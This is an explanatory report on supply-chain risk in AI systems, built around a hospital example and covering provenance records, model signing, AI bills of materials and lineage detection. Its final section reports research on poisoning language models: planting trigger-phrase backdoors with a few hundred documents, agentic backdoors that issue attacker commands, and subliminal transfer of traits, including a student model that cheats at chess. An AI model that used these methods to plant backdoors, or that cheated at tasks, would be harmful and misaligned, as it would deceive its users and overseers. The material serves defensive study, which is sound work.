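# Supply-chain risk in AI systems: origin, suppliers, updates and independent checks

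## What an AI system is made of and how its supply can fail

An AI system is software built around a trained model, and the organisation that uses it has usually made very little of it. The data, the model, the code around the model, the chips and the data centre tend to come from different firms. Any part that can come from a separate supplier is an *AI component*, and the AI supply chain is the network of firms and other bodies that provide these parts to one another. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls an organisation "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that make the other's AI work possible, and calls the recipient "downstream". Many organisations are both. Microsoft, for example, receives models from OpenAI, and ByteDance has had access to OpenAI's models through a licence for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

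Cen and colleagues tried to map the network, starting with 36 large model developers. They searched the web for each developer's deals and partnerships month by month from November 2022, and had a language model pick out the relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. The resulting map covers about 9,700 organisations. They compared 50 of the relationships with their sources and found that 45 were fully correct and one had the wrong status, but they could not check the other four. The map is densest around the big developers and misses private contracts, so a hospital that wants to know which model a vendor's product runs on will probably have to ask the vendor.

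How far up the supply chain to look depends on the purpose. In *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Brackett (2026) includes raw materials and manufacturing capacity in the chain but cautions policymakers against defining it too broadly. A buyer of AI tools can start with a shorter list: data, training, weights, fine-tuning, software libraries, chips, cloud services and hosted access.

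### The parts, from data to hosted access

Developers of large language models, which learn from text to produce text, start by gathering enormous quantities of data, much of it from the web, then filter it and remove duplicates. Several parties may have handled the data before the developer does. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) distinguishes the people who create data, those who store it, those who define a collection and those who choose a collection for training. Someone can host part of a web-scale dataset without knowing that the dataset exists.

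In training, software feeds the data through a neural network and adjusts the network's numbers over millions of small steps to improve its predictions. The final numbers, called *weights*, determine how the model behaves. Training a large model from scratch costs so much that few organisations do it. Most others start from weights that one of these organisations has released or rents out.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, to suit a model to a task or make it follow instructions. It can change all the weights, or leave them unchanged and produce a small extra file, called an adapter, that works properly only with the exact model the fine-tuner started from. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, an open industry project, different teams typically handle initial training, fine-tuning and deployment, and keep the model in separate storage between these stages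 (*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain*, 2025). An insider with write access to one of those stores can change the model for everyone further down the chain.

An AI system also depends on software libraries, the ready-made code that loads a model, passes it text and returns its output. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) measures this code across 48 open-source projects, each with documented production use, that together cover everything from data collection to answering users. The projects depend directly on 4,664 packages. Including indirect dependencies brings the total to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. For each line in the packages an operator chooses, nearly four more come from indirect dependencies. A hospital that only runs a finished model would need much less code, since the 48 projects include tools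 for training. The total for the full set is somewhat low, because Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace the indirect dependencies of the C and C++ parts.

More components sit between the user and the model: filters that block certain inputs and outputs, a store of documents from which the system fetches passages, and instructions that the operator adds to each request. Each can have its own maker and update schedule.

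All of it runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics processors, which come with drivers and firmware. A new driver can change how a chip does arithmetic and so alter a model's output, even though the weights stay the same. Operators often store the weights at lower precision to save memory. The compressed model tends to keep the original's name, though it can be less accurate where exact figures matter, such as in drug doses. Many users rent the chips from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, Azure or Google Cloud.

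The last item on the list is access to the model. A *hosted model* runs on the supplier's or a cloud firm's machines, and the user sends it text and gets text back over a network. An *open-weight model* has weights the user can download and run. The supplier of a hosted model can replace it or switch it off without touching anything on the user's side. Nobody can do that to a downloaded file, but the user has to run it, secure it and notice when something is wrong with it.

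### Why weights are unlike code

Ordinary code consists of explicit instructions that a programmer can read. If a summariser's code contained a rule to leave out drug allergies, a reviewer could in principle find the line. A model's weights contain no such line because what the model has learned is spread across all the numbers together, and Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that its behaviour "cannot be inferred from inspection alone". Testers have to run the model on patients' notes to find out how it handles them, and the tests cover only the notes someone thought to try.

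Versions of a model are also harder to compare than versions of ordinary software. A program can list the lines of code that changed between two software versions, but two versions of a model may differ in almost every number, and a doctor could not tell from a list of those differences whether the new one handles allergies worse. The size of the change is a poor guide too. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that altering a few weights might have little noticeable effect up to a critical threshold, beyond which behaviour shifts dramatically. With much ordinary software, an outsider can recompile the source code and compare the result with what the supplier shipped. This check doesn't work for a model, because two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines give different weights.

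### A hospital group as the running example

Suppose a hospital group buys five AI tools from five vendors. One drafts letters to patients, one assigns billing codes, one sorts incoming messages by urgency, one answers staff questions about hospital policy, and one reads chest X-rays. The first four all call the same hosted language model. The X-ray tool uses a model that its vendor trained. The group also runs its own summariser for consultation notes, using an open-weight model that staff downloaded and access through an open-source library.

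The purchasing department sees five contracts. None is with the company that supplies the hosted model, and there is no contract for the summariser.

Sheh and Geappen list the components of a summariser like this as the base model and its training data, whatever went into fine-tuning, the documents the system retrieves, the standing instructions and the program that the user sees. In their example of a failure, a summary of a meeting between doctor and patient contains invented test results. They suggest that examining the supply chain might reveal contributing causes, such as outdated textbooks or medical-themed fiction in a dataset. They also point out that an organisation can acquire AI without buying any. For example, an update to a tablet that runs medical records software might add a predictive keyboard that uses a model, and the staff who type on it may not realise this.

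### Three kinds of failure

*Deliberate tampering* means that someone alters a component to harm or deceive the people who use it. LiteLLM, an open-source library through which programs call many different models, is the sort of library the group's summariser might depend on. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 attackers published a release of it that steals cloud credentials and keys for AI services. They used one LiteLLM engineer's GitHub account to change and start the release process, a second engineer's to approve the release and a third's to delete the records. The Python Package Index, the main public store of Python code, carried the bad version for an hour and three quarters. Ready-to-run images tagged "latest" contained it for about two and a half hours, so a system that automatically fetched the latest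 version during that time would have installed it without anyone at the hospital doing anything.

Four weeks later the same thing happened to Microsoft. Two releases of its official toolkit for building AI agents carried code that steals credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026). The toolkit still worked normally, and the malicious code ran every time Python started, whether or not anyone used the toolkit. In both cases the attackers sought passwords and access tokens through an AI library, and there is no sign that they wanted to change what any model writes. Tampering can also reach a model's weights and leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The defences against tampering are records of where a component came from and how it changed along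 the way, searches for hidden behaviour, and limits on what a compromised component could reach.

An *unintended fault or change* happens without an attacker. The supplier may make a change deliberately but not foresee how it will affect one user among thousands. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion image-text pairs that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. Nobody could list all the models derived from it. Most faults are harder to see. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a case in which, within the same two weeks, one update rebuilds a system's document index, another tightens a filter and a third edits the standing instructions. The answers get worse, but response times and error rates look normal because the software doesn't crash when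 it fetches a less relevant passage.

An update to the hosted model could change four tools in the hospital on the same day, and the four vendors might know no more about it than the hospital does. It helps to control when a component changes and to have someone other than the supplier run a fixed set of tests before and after the change.

*Loss of supply* means that a component becomes unavailable, temporarily or permanently. On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini were all largely unavailable for some hours, according to *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* in the Slovenian magazine Monitor. Anthropic, which makes Claude, identified its fault within fifteen minutes and had a fix in place almost three hours after the trouble began. A customer with a backup supplier might have found that one down as well. Policy decisions can also cut off supply. In mid-2026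 Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models in response to a US government directive. Lee, in *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, treats the suspension as a warning, with higher stakes for healthcare than for a bank's customer service.

If the hosted model became unavailable, the hospital group would lose four tools at once but keep the X-ray reader and the summariser. Preparing for that means finding out which governments can compel a supplier, how many products depend on the same supplier, and what could replace it.

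The three kinds of failure have different causes, but the user often sees only the symptom. A hospital ward that starts getting bad summaries can't tell at first whether an attacker or a careless update is to blame. Responding to one failure can also cause another. For example, an organisation that removes a library because it contains malicious code can lose every tool that needed it.

### From software security to AI

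Security specialists worried about most of these risks before AI. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, connects three incidents. In 2018, malware reached the chip manufacturer TSMC through an outside supplier. In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds and got into thousands of networks. In 2022, a fake component of the AI framework PyTorch stole users' data. Sheh and Geappen compare AI with food manufacturing. A manufacturer that records the batch number of every ingredient can recall only the jars that contain a bad batch, and it can warn the supplier, who warns other customers. They complain that AI has no tracing system as well established.

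Government advice specific to AI is recent. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations* in October 2025. In March 2026 it issued a revised edition jointly with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance covers data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services, and suggests a question to ask the supplier about most of the risks. The revised edition adds advice to hold outside data on isolated machines and test it before use, to test a model's performance at the start and periodically afterwards, and to require an AI bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of a system's components and their origins.

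The agencies acknowledge that comparing a file's digital fingerprint with the one its publisher gives will reveal changes made in transit, but not changes made before publication. They write mainly about attackers. Where they can, they match each risk to a US catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and for poor or biased data they put "None (not an intentional attack)". On loss of supply, they do little more than suggest writing continuity requirements into contracts. The October edition cited research in which around 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning, the malicious alteration of training data. The March edition changed this to "several organisations", so it would be unwise to rely on the earlier figure.

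The report by Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre and Plexal, a British innovation company, focuses more on who is responsible for what. It divides a system into five layers: hardware, computing infrastructure, an "AI core" of data, algorithm and model, deployment, and the connections to users and other software. It then identifies "grey zones" where control is split or unclear. The hospital group has at least three of these, in its vendors' use of a hosted model, its downloaded weights and its open-source library. In a survey for the report, 14 of 18 respondents (78%) had limited or partial visibility of their own AI supply chain, and five (28%) had changed vendors over trust or compliance. The respondents came from 13 organisations, including Microsoft, Cisco and BAE Systems, and had signed up for a workshop on the subject, so they probably knew more about their suppliers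 than a typical hospital does.

Much of what the agencies recommend involves asking the supplier, whose answers are one of two kinds of evidence. Evidence about a component or firm is *supplier assurance* if the supplier produces, commissions or pays for it. It is *independent assurance* if it comes from a party that neither made the component nor depends on the supplier for its method, management or money. A vendor's accuracy report on its letter-writing tool is supplier assurance. The hospital group could get independent assurance by asking a university department with no ties to the vendor to test the tool on the group's own letters, using a method the department chose.

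## How the origin of a model is recorded and checked

The hospital group has no contract for its summariser, so no supplier is obliged to tell it where the model came from. It has only the file its staff downloaded and whatever the people who made and posted the file wrote about it. A component's *provenance* is the record of where it came from, who made it, what it was made from and how it was changed. *Lineage* is the part of that record that names the earlier models a model derives from. Cryptographic tools can stop others from altering such a record, but they can't show whether the original author wrote the truth.

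### From the hash to the loaded model

Suppose the hospital's staff downloaded the files that the model's producer released. The producer computes a *hash* of each file, a short string that depends on every byte in it, and puts the hashes in a list. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and with a modern function such as SHA-256 nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The hospital recomputes the hashes after downloading. If they match, it has the files on the list, but it doesn't know who wrote the list. An attacker who took over the producer's account on the model hub could have replaced both the model and the list.

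A model's producer can sign a list of the model's files and their hashes with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact list. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. One signature covers the whole list and sits in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change. A hospital using the model still has to know whose key to expect, because an impostor can sign a tampered model with their own key and the check will succeed. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) therefore tells users to decide which identities they trust before they check any signature. If the signature then matches the producer's key, the hospital knows that someone with that key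 approved these files and that nobody has changed them since, but not how the producer made them.

For that it needs an *attestation*, a signed statement about a component or a step in making it. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes claims about a file's integrity, claims about how it was made and from what, and claims about its properties, such as a test score. The summariser's producer could state the hashes of the training data, the version of the training code and the type of machine. The hospital would then know who made the statement and that nobody had edited it, but the statement could still be false. The signature mainly helps if the claim turns out to be untrue, because the producer can't deny having made it and users can stop trusting that producer. An insider can alter a model between the end of training and its release, so the coalition recommends signing as early as possible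 and again at publication.

The producer can also publish the signature in a public log, for example through *Sigstore*, a free signing service. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), the publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the file, and the service adds the signature to the log. There is no long-lived key to steal, and a producer can watch the log for signatures in its name that it never made. The hospital can confirm that the signature is in the log, but not which site its copy came from, because the same signed file has the same signature on every hub. The log also doesn't show whether an attestation is true, since false ones can be added just as easily.

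The hospital should check the model right after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory. Many systems do neither. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used platform for running models on clusters of machines. Usually, a small program downloads the weights each time a copy of the model starts, and nothing checks them against a hash or signature. The paper proposes that the program check both. Comparing the file with a hash the operator recorded in advance catches corruption or a swapped file. A signature check catches a replacement even if the attacker controls the storage and everything stored beside the model. However, it would accept an old version with known flaws if the producer had once signed it, so the hospital would want to check the recorded hash as well.

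Hashing the files as they arrive added less than 0.1% to delivery time in Kliukovkin's measurements, while hashing them in a separate pass afterwards added as much as 53%. The proposal was still under review in July 2026. It checks the files only once, at start-up, so another program with access to the same storage could alter them after that. Unless that happened, the hospital would know that it was running what the producer signed.

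### Who signs, and who checks

Adoption of model signing is further along among producers than among users. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and OpenSSF has since built the same format into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models. But Kliukovkin found that checking signatures at the point of use "remains manual". Red Hat ships a tool that adds the check automatically, but only for the parts of a system that an operator selects. The hospital therefore gets no benefit from a producer's signature unless it sets up checking itself.

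NVIDIA's instructions use a few commands to install the checking tool, download the model and its signature, fetch the company's certificate and run the check. The model, signature and certificate all come from NVIDIA, so an attacker who controlled all three downloads could make a forged model pass. A careful user would get the certificate by another route or reuse one saved from an earlier visit.

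### A valid signature on bad content

Even a correctly performed signature check can pass a malicious file, as customers of the US software company SolarWinds found in 2020. Attackers got into the computers on which the company compiled Orion, its network-monitoring product. According to a January 2021 analysis by the security firm CrowdStrike, the attackers' tool detected when Orion was being compiled, swapped one source file for a version containing a backdoor, and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the finished update with its own certificate and sent it out, so customers who checked the signature found it valid. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update. Another security firm, FireEye, discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own systems.

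The SolarWinds attackers didn't need a signing key, because they tampered with the product before the company signed it. The Coalition for Secure AI mentions the attack as a case of leaked signing keys, which seems wrong. Short-lived certificates protect against stolen keys, but they wouldn't have stopped this attack. The second LiteLLM attack of 2026, in October, also went through the project's own release process. If someone altered the summariser's weights on the producer's machines before signing, or poisoned its training data, the model would likewise get a genuine signature.

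Recompiling ordinary software from its source code exposes this kind of tampering, because the altered build doesn't match. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, note that more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a Linux distribution, are now identical when rebuilt. They asked whether the same check works for compressed AI models.

### When the producer signed a different file

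People who run models on their own machines typically use a compressed copy, often made by a third party, with each weight rounded to about four bits. The hospital's file may well be a third-party copy. If so, the producer's signature covers only the original weights. The third party can sign the copy, but that signature shows only who made it, and a dishonest third party can validly sign a backdoored file. To check that the copy came from the original, someone has to compress the original again and see whether the same file comes out.

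Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded repositories of such files on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, in August 2026. Two contained no weights. None of the other 198 recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the compression with confidence. By a generous count, the original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of them. All 198 lacked a record of the software environment, for which the file format has no field.

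The zero is due more to poor record-keeping than to any impossibility of recreating the files. Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate eight files from four repositories that disclose a good deal, but the published information was enough for only one. They then added exactly how the publisher had treated each block of weights, and a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and adds. With these two missing details, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on an ordinary x86 machine. In a separate test, fixing the compiler setting also made an Apple computer and a Linux machine produce identical files, with no measurable loss of quality.

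Publishers could make these files checkable with little effort, but they mostly don't at present. The hospital could avoid the problem by downloading the signed original and compressing it itself, but it would still be exposed to weights that an attacker designed to look harmless at full precision and misbehave once compressed. Liu and Tsai say their method cannot detect such weights.

### What the G7 agencies want on the list

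Hashes and signatures help only if someone has recorded which components a system contains. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, in which the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies cooperate, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. It expands the outline in the group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The French agency, ANSSI, has a page for the text dated 13 May, titled *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), and the US agency, CISA, links to a copy on the site of its German counterpart, BSI.

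The document groups 50 elements into seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | who wrote the bill of materials, when, with which tool, and their signature |
| System level properties | 9 | components, producer, data flows, intended use |
| Models | 13 | name, producer, version, hash, description, training, licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | origin, hash, sensitivity, licence |
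| Infrastructure | 2 | software the system needs to run, and a link to a hardware list |
| Security properties | 4 | controls, certifications, known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | security test results, uptime and similar measures |

In the model cluster, the *producer* field can hold several names, so it can include both the company that trained the base model and the one that fine-tuned it. If the producer gives no *version*, the author of the bill should enter "unknown". The *hash* field holds the hash of the weights or model file, and a companion field names the function that computed it. An author without access to the file should enter "unknown" here as well. Lineage has no field of its own, so the predecessor model and any known derivatives go in the *description*, along with the model's capabilities and limitations. Software can compare two hashes automatically,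 but a sentence in a description is much harder to search, and an author could easily omit the base model without leaving a blank field for anyone to notice.

The hash will often be missing for the hospital's other tools. Four of them call a hosted model whose weights the vendors never see, so an honest vendor would have to enter "unknown" for the hash unless the model's supplier provided it. The record would still be useful, because the purchasing department might learn from the producer and version fields that the four products share a model.

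The minimum elements for a bill of materials that CISA and its G7 partners released are "not mandatory". Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's note, contrasts them with parallel duties under the EU's AI Act, which will bind companies once they take effect. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) is also voluntary, though it recommends that buyers ask for an SBOM. It covers all kinds of software, and 17 partner agencies co-signed it in July. Unlike the 2021 version, it includes a hash for each component and the author's signature. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group concedes that a bill of materials is not enough by itself and has to feed into tools that look up known vulnerabilities.

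### Records made while the model trains

A producer who fills in a bill of materials after training a model can get it wrong or lie. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a training service that generates the bill itself. A developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the settings through a restricted interface, and can't run any other code on the service's machines. The service trains the model in an isolated container, records the software environment, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the result. Anyone with the service's public key can later check whether a given model or dataset is the one in the record.

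In tests by Vandendriessche and colleagues on a single computer with a consumer graphics card, producing the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds per job on average. That was 3% of the shortest training run, which lasted 13 seconds, and 0.2% of the longest, which lasted just under four minutes. The time barely changed because the tests varied the number of passes over the data, which doesn't affect the size of the files to be hashed. Hashing the weights of a large language model, which can be hundreds of gigabytes, would take far longer, though probably still a tiny share of the training time.

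The prototype's restrictions matter more than its overhead. It supports one framework and accepts only tasks that sort tables or images into categories or predict numbers from them, so nobody could use it to train a model like the summariser's. The service accepts a poisoned dataset in the right format and records its hash correctly. If the developer starts from an existing model, the record contains that model's hash but not its history. Anyone who controlled the service or its one signing key could forge records. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency might back such a platform. If a model producer ran it for its own models, the records would still be the supplier's own assurance, in a better format.

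Other projects rely on trusted hardware. In Atlas and Laminator, a protected area of the processor runs the work and signs a statement about what it ran. AICert uses measurements that a security chip takes when the machine starts. This approach could give developers more freedom, because they can still run their own code. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that it ties users to particular hardware, and that researchers have found ways to extract secrets from such protected areas.

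*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what the hospital needs, because it describes a tool that documents a model in use. Software agents record the model before it loads, while it runs and afterwards, and look up known vulnerabilities in its libraries. In a simulated secure research environment with a model that predicts cancer outcomes, 96.2% of the vulnerability matches were correct and manual work fell by 63%. The simulation used one standard workflow, which is an easy setting. The paper also cites studies in which different bill-of-materials generators listed different components for the same software.

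### Missing and false origins

Most models on the hubs come with much less than this. Of the 1.92 million Hugging Face models that *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers, 29.6% name a base model and 7.1% declare their training datasets. Some of the rest have no base model to name, but *modelDNA* (2026) cites a separate mapping project that found no documented parent for more than 60% of models. Uploaders type in these entries themselves, and usually nobody checks them. In September 2024, Reflection-70B attracted attention as a breakthrough in fine-tuning until volunteers compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims didn't hold up.

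A model's name on a hub can become misleading even if the original entry was accurate. A Hugging Face model's address is made up of an account name and a model name. If the owner deletes the account, someone else may be able to register the same name and upload a different model to the old address, where programs will download it in place of the original. In 2025 researchers at Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that they could use this method to take over names still used in Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues. If the hospital has recorded the hash of its summariser, the next download after such a swap will fail.

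Hashes don't help when a producer doesn't say where its model came from. On 19 March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched Composer 2 as its own new model. The next day the Chinese AI company Moonshot said in a post, reproduced by Willison (2026), that Composer 2 was built on its open-weight model Kimi K2.5, which Cursor used under an authorised commercial arrangement through the hosting company Fireworks AI. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger conceded that it was "a miss" not to have named the base from the start, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that a Cursor employee put the base model's share at about a quarter of the pretraining. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that the next version, Composer 2.5, has the same base.

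Nobody seems to have broken a rule, but customers with a policy on Chinese models could not apply it to Composer 2 at launch. Signing every file of the model and publishing the signatures would not have changed that. A bill of materials that followed the G7 approach would have had a place for Moonshot's name, but Cursor would still have had to choose to fill it in.

### Inferring lineage from the model itself

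If the record is missing or doubtful, an investigator can compare the model's weights with those of possible parent models. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so related models tend to be far more alike than models trained from scratch by different teams. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs of open-weight language models using only their weights. A measure of how strongly the weights act in different directions reliably separated independently trained models. Another, of how closely those directions line up, could distinguish models that share a base but differ in later training.

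*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) proposes a method for detecting related models and tests it on pairs whose relationship is known. The first benchmark has 52 pairs of small networks, of which 30 are parent and descendant and 22 are unrelated. The descendants had gone through fine-tuning, pruning, compression or random changes to their weights. The second has 45 pairs of small language models, 21 related and 24 unrelated. The method ranked every related pair above every unrelated one in both benchmarks. So did a plain measure of similarity between the weights, which suggests that the benchmarks were too easy to show much difference between methods. They were also small. With no false alarms in 22 unrelated pairs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 13%. The language models had around 30 million parameters, a tiny fraction of what the summariser's model would have.

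Both benchmarks count a *distilled* model, one trained to imitate another model's answers without copying its weights, as unrelated to that other model. This is a reasonable definition of inherited weights, but a buyer asking where a model came from might well want to know about the imitation, and a test on weights is not designed to find it.

*modelDNA* is designed to avoid false accusations, the worst kind of mistake for such a tool. It sorts pairs of models into eight categories with a probability for each, returns no verdict when the evidence is weak, and shows the scores of unrelated models next to each result for comparison. This caution seems right given the size of the hubs. If a test wrongly linked one unrelated pair in a hundred, comparing the summariser with a thousand possible parents would produce about ten false matches.

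None of this works for the hospital's four tools that call a hosted model, because nobody outside the supplier can see the weights. An investigator can only send questions and compare the answers with those of known models. In 2024 Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese reported that their tool LLMmap could identify which of 42 model versions was behind an application with over 95% accuracy, after as few as eight questions. However, the tool chooses only among models it already knows. Recognising a parent model would be harder if a company had since trained it heavily, as Cursor had with Composer 2. A match would be a good reason to question a vendor, but weak proof on its own.

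### Why a training claim is harder to verify than a file

Checking a file takes one computation that gives the same answer on any machine, but checking a claim about how a model was trained is harder. If the summariser's producer claims to have trained the model on a particular set of licensed medical texts, repeating the training would require the data, the code and a great deal of money, and would still produce different weights.

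The compression experiments give an idea of how quickly repeatability breaks down. Before compressing a model, a publisher often runs it over a sample of text to find out which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai repeated this step for one small model with the same text and the same software release. All 186 sets of values differed slightly from the publisher's, typically by about five parts in 100,000. When they compressed the model with their own values, 141 of its 335 blocks of weights changed. This step was a single pass over the text with the weights held fixed. Training involves vast numbers of passes, each starting from weights that the previous ones have altered, so small differences could easily grow.

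A verifier that accepts an approximate match has to decide how much difference to allow, and someone could cheat without exceeding that margin. In Liu and Tsai's tests of compressed files, tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary variation between machines, and their statistical test missed a targeted change to one part of the model. The margin for a whole training run would presumably have to be much wider.

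The producer can instead sign a statement of the data's hashes, but somebody has to connect that statement to the finished weights. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), there is still no efficient way to do this cryptographically for models that derive from one another. The statement may also be incomplete. If the producer used eleven datasets but lists only ten, all ten hashes will still match. Only someone who observed the whole training run can confirm a claim such as "we used no patient records", because it covers every input. Services like AIBoMGen therefore control every input, and they would have to be in place before training starts. For a model it has already downloaded, the hospital can ask the producer whether anyone outside the company observed the training.

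## What a tampered model can hide and how it is looked for

Even with a valid signature, the summariser's weights could contain something harmful that the producer added or failed to notice. If it affected every note, it would soon draw complaints. A backdoor could go unnoticed for much longer. For example, a summariser that left out drug allergies only when a note contained an odd phrase would seem to work normally until that phrase appeared.

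### Ways into the weights

Anyone can publish text on the web that ends up in a training dataset. Fine-tuning datasets are smaller and harder to reach, but outside contractors often supply them, and one of them could be working for an attacker. An attacker can also publish a tampered model or adapter for others to build on. According to *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a malicious adapter can keep its backdoor even after users merge it with harmless ones. A model fine-tuned from a backdoored one may well inherit the backdoor, so the summariser's producer could pass one on without knowing it.

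The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre distinguishes three kinds of poisoning: one makes a model worse in general, one biases it on particular subjects, and one plants a backdoor. The first two affect how the model responds to ordinary inputs, so a tester has a fair chance of seeing them. Most detection research therefore concerns backdoors.

### How many documents an attacker needs

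Earlier experiments on poisoned training data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters, that could mean about 260 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which is a lot of text to smuggle into a dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tests whether the share matters. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double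 the standard amount, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents to teach models to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. With 250 of these documents in the training data, models of every size tested did so by the end of training, but with 100 none did so reliably. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The pattern was the same when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

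Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and measure. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier work found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. An attacker's main problem may be getting any document into the dataset at all. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee a place for one web page could make that page longer.

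In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the text used to pretrain models of up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived this training. When the trigger was a string that could occur naturally on the victim's machine, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string planted in the input. With the natural trigger, the rate for the smallest model was only 13.1%, so larger models may be more vulnerable.

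The 0.1% here was 100 million tokens, more than 200 times what Souly and colleagues used. At the lowest rate Hu and colleagues tried, roughly 500,000 tokens, the attack still sometimes worked. The evidence suggests that a few hundred documents can be enough to plant something, but it doesn't show that they can reliably plant a complex behaviour in a finished product.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

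A careful enough filter could find poisoned documents, because they contain the trigger and the bad behaviour. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that contains nothing for such a filter to find. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then says "cat" more often than it did before.

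Traits more serious than a fondness for cats can pass the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They trained a student, built on the same base model, on number sequences that the teacher had generated, which contained no names or French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In another experiment, a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game passed on the habit through numbers. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training.

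In both experiments the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the finished text. The backdoor also passed to a student that saw only finished sequences, but this took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000. A company that trains a small model from its own large one often has the probabilities, while someone who only buys a dataset usually doesn't.

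Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended heavily on the settings of the adapter used in fine-tuning and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. Before one fine-tuning run, a student model named the wolf in 8.9% of answers. Afterwards, it did so in 50.4% of answers under the standing instructions it had seen in training, but in 12.9% with no instructions.

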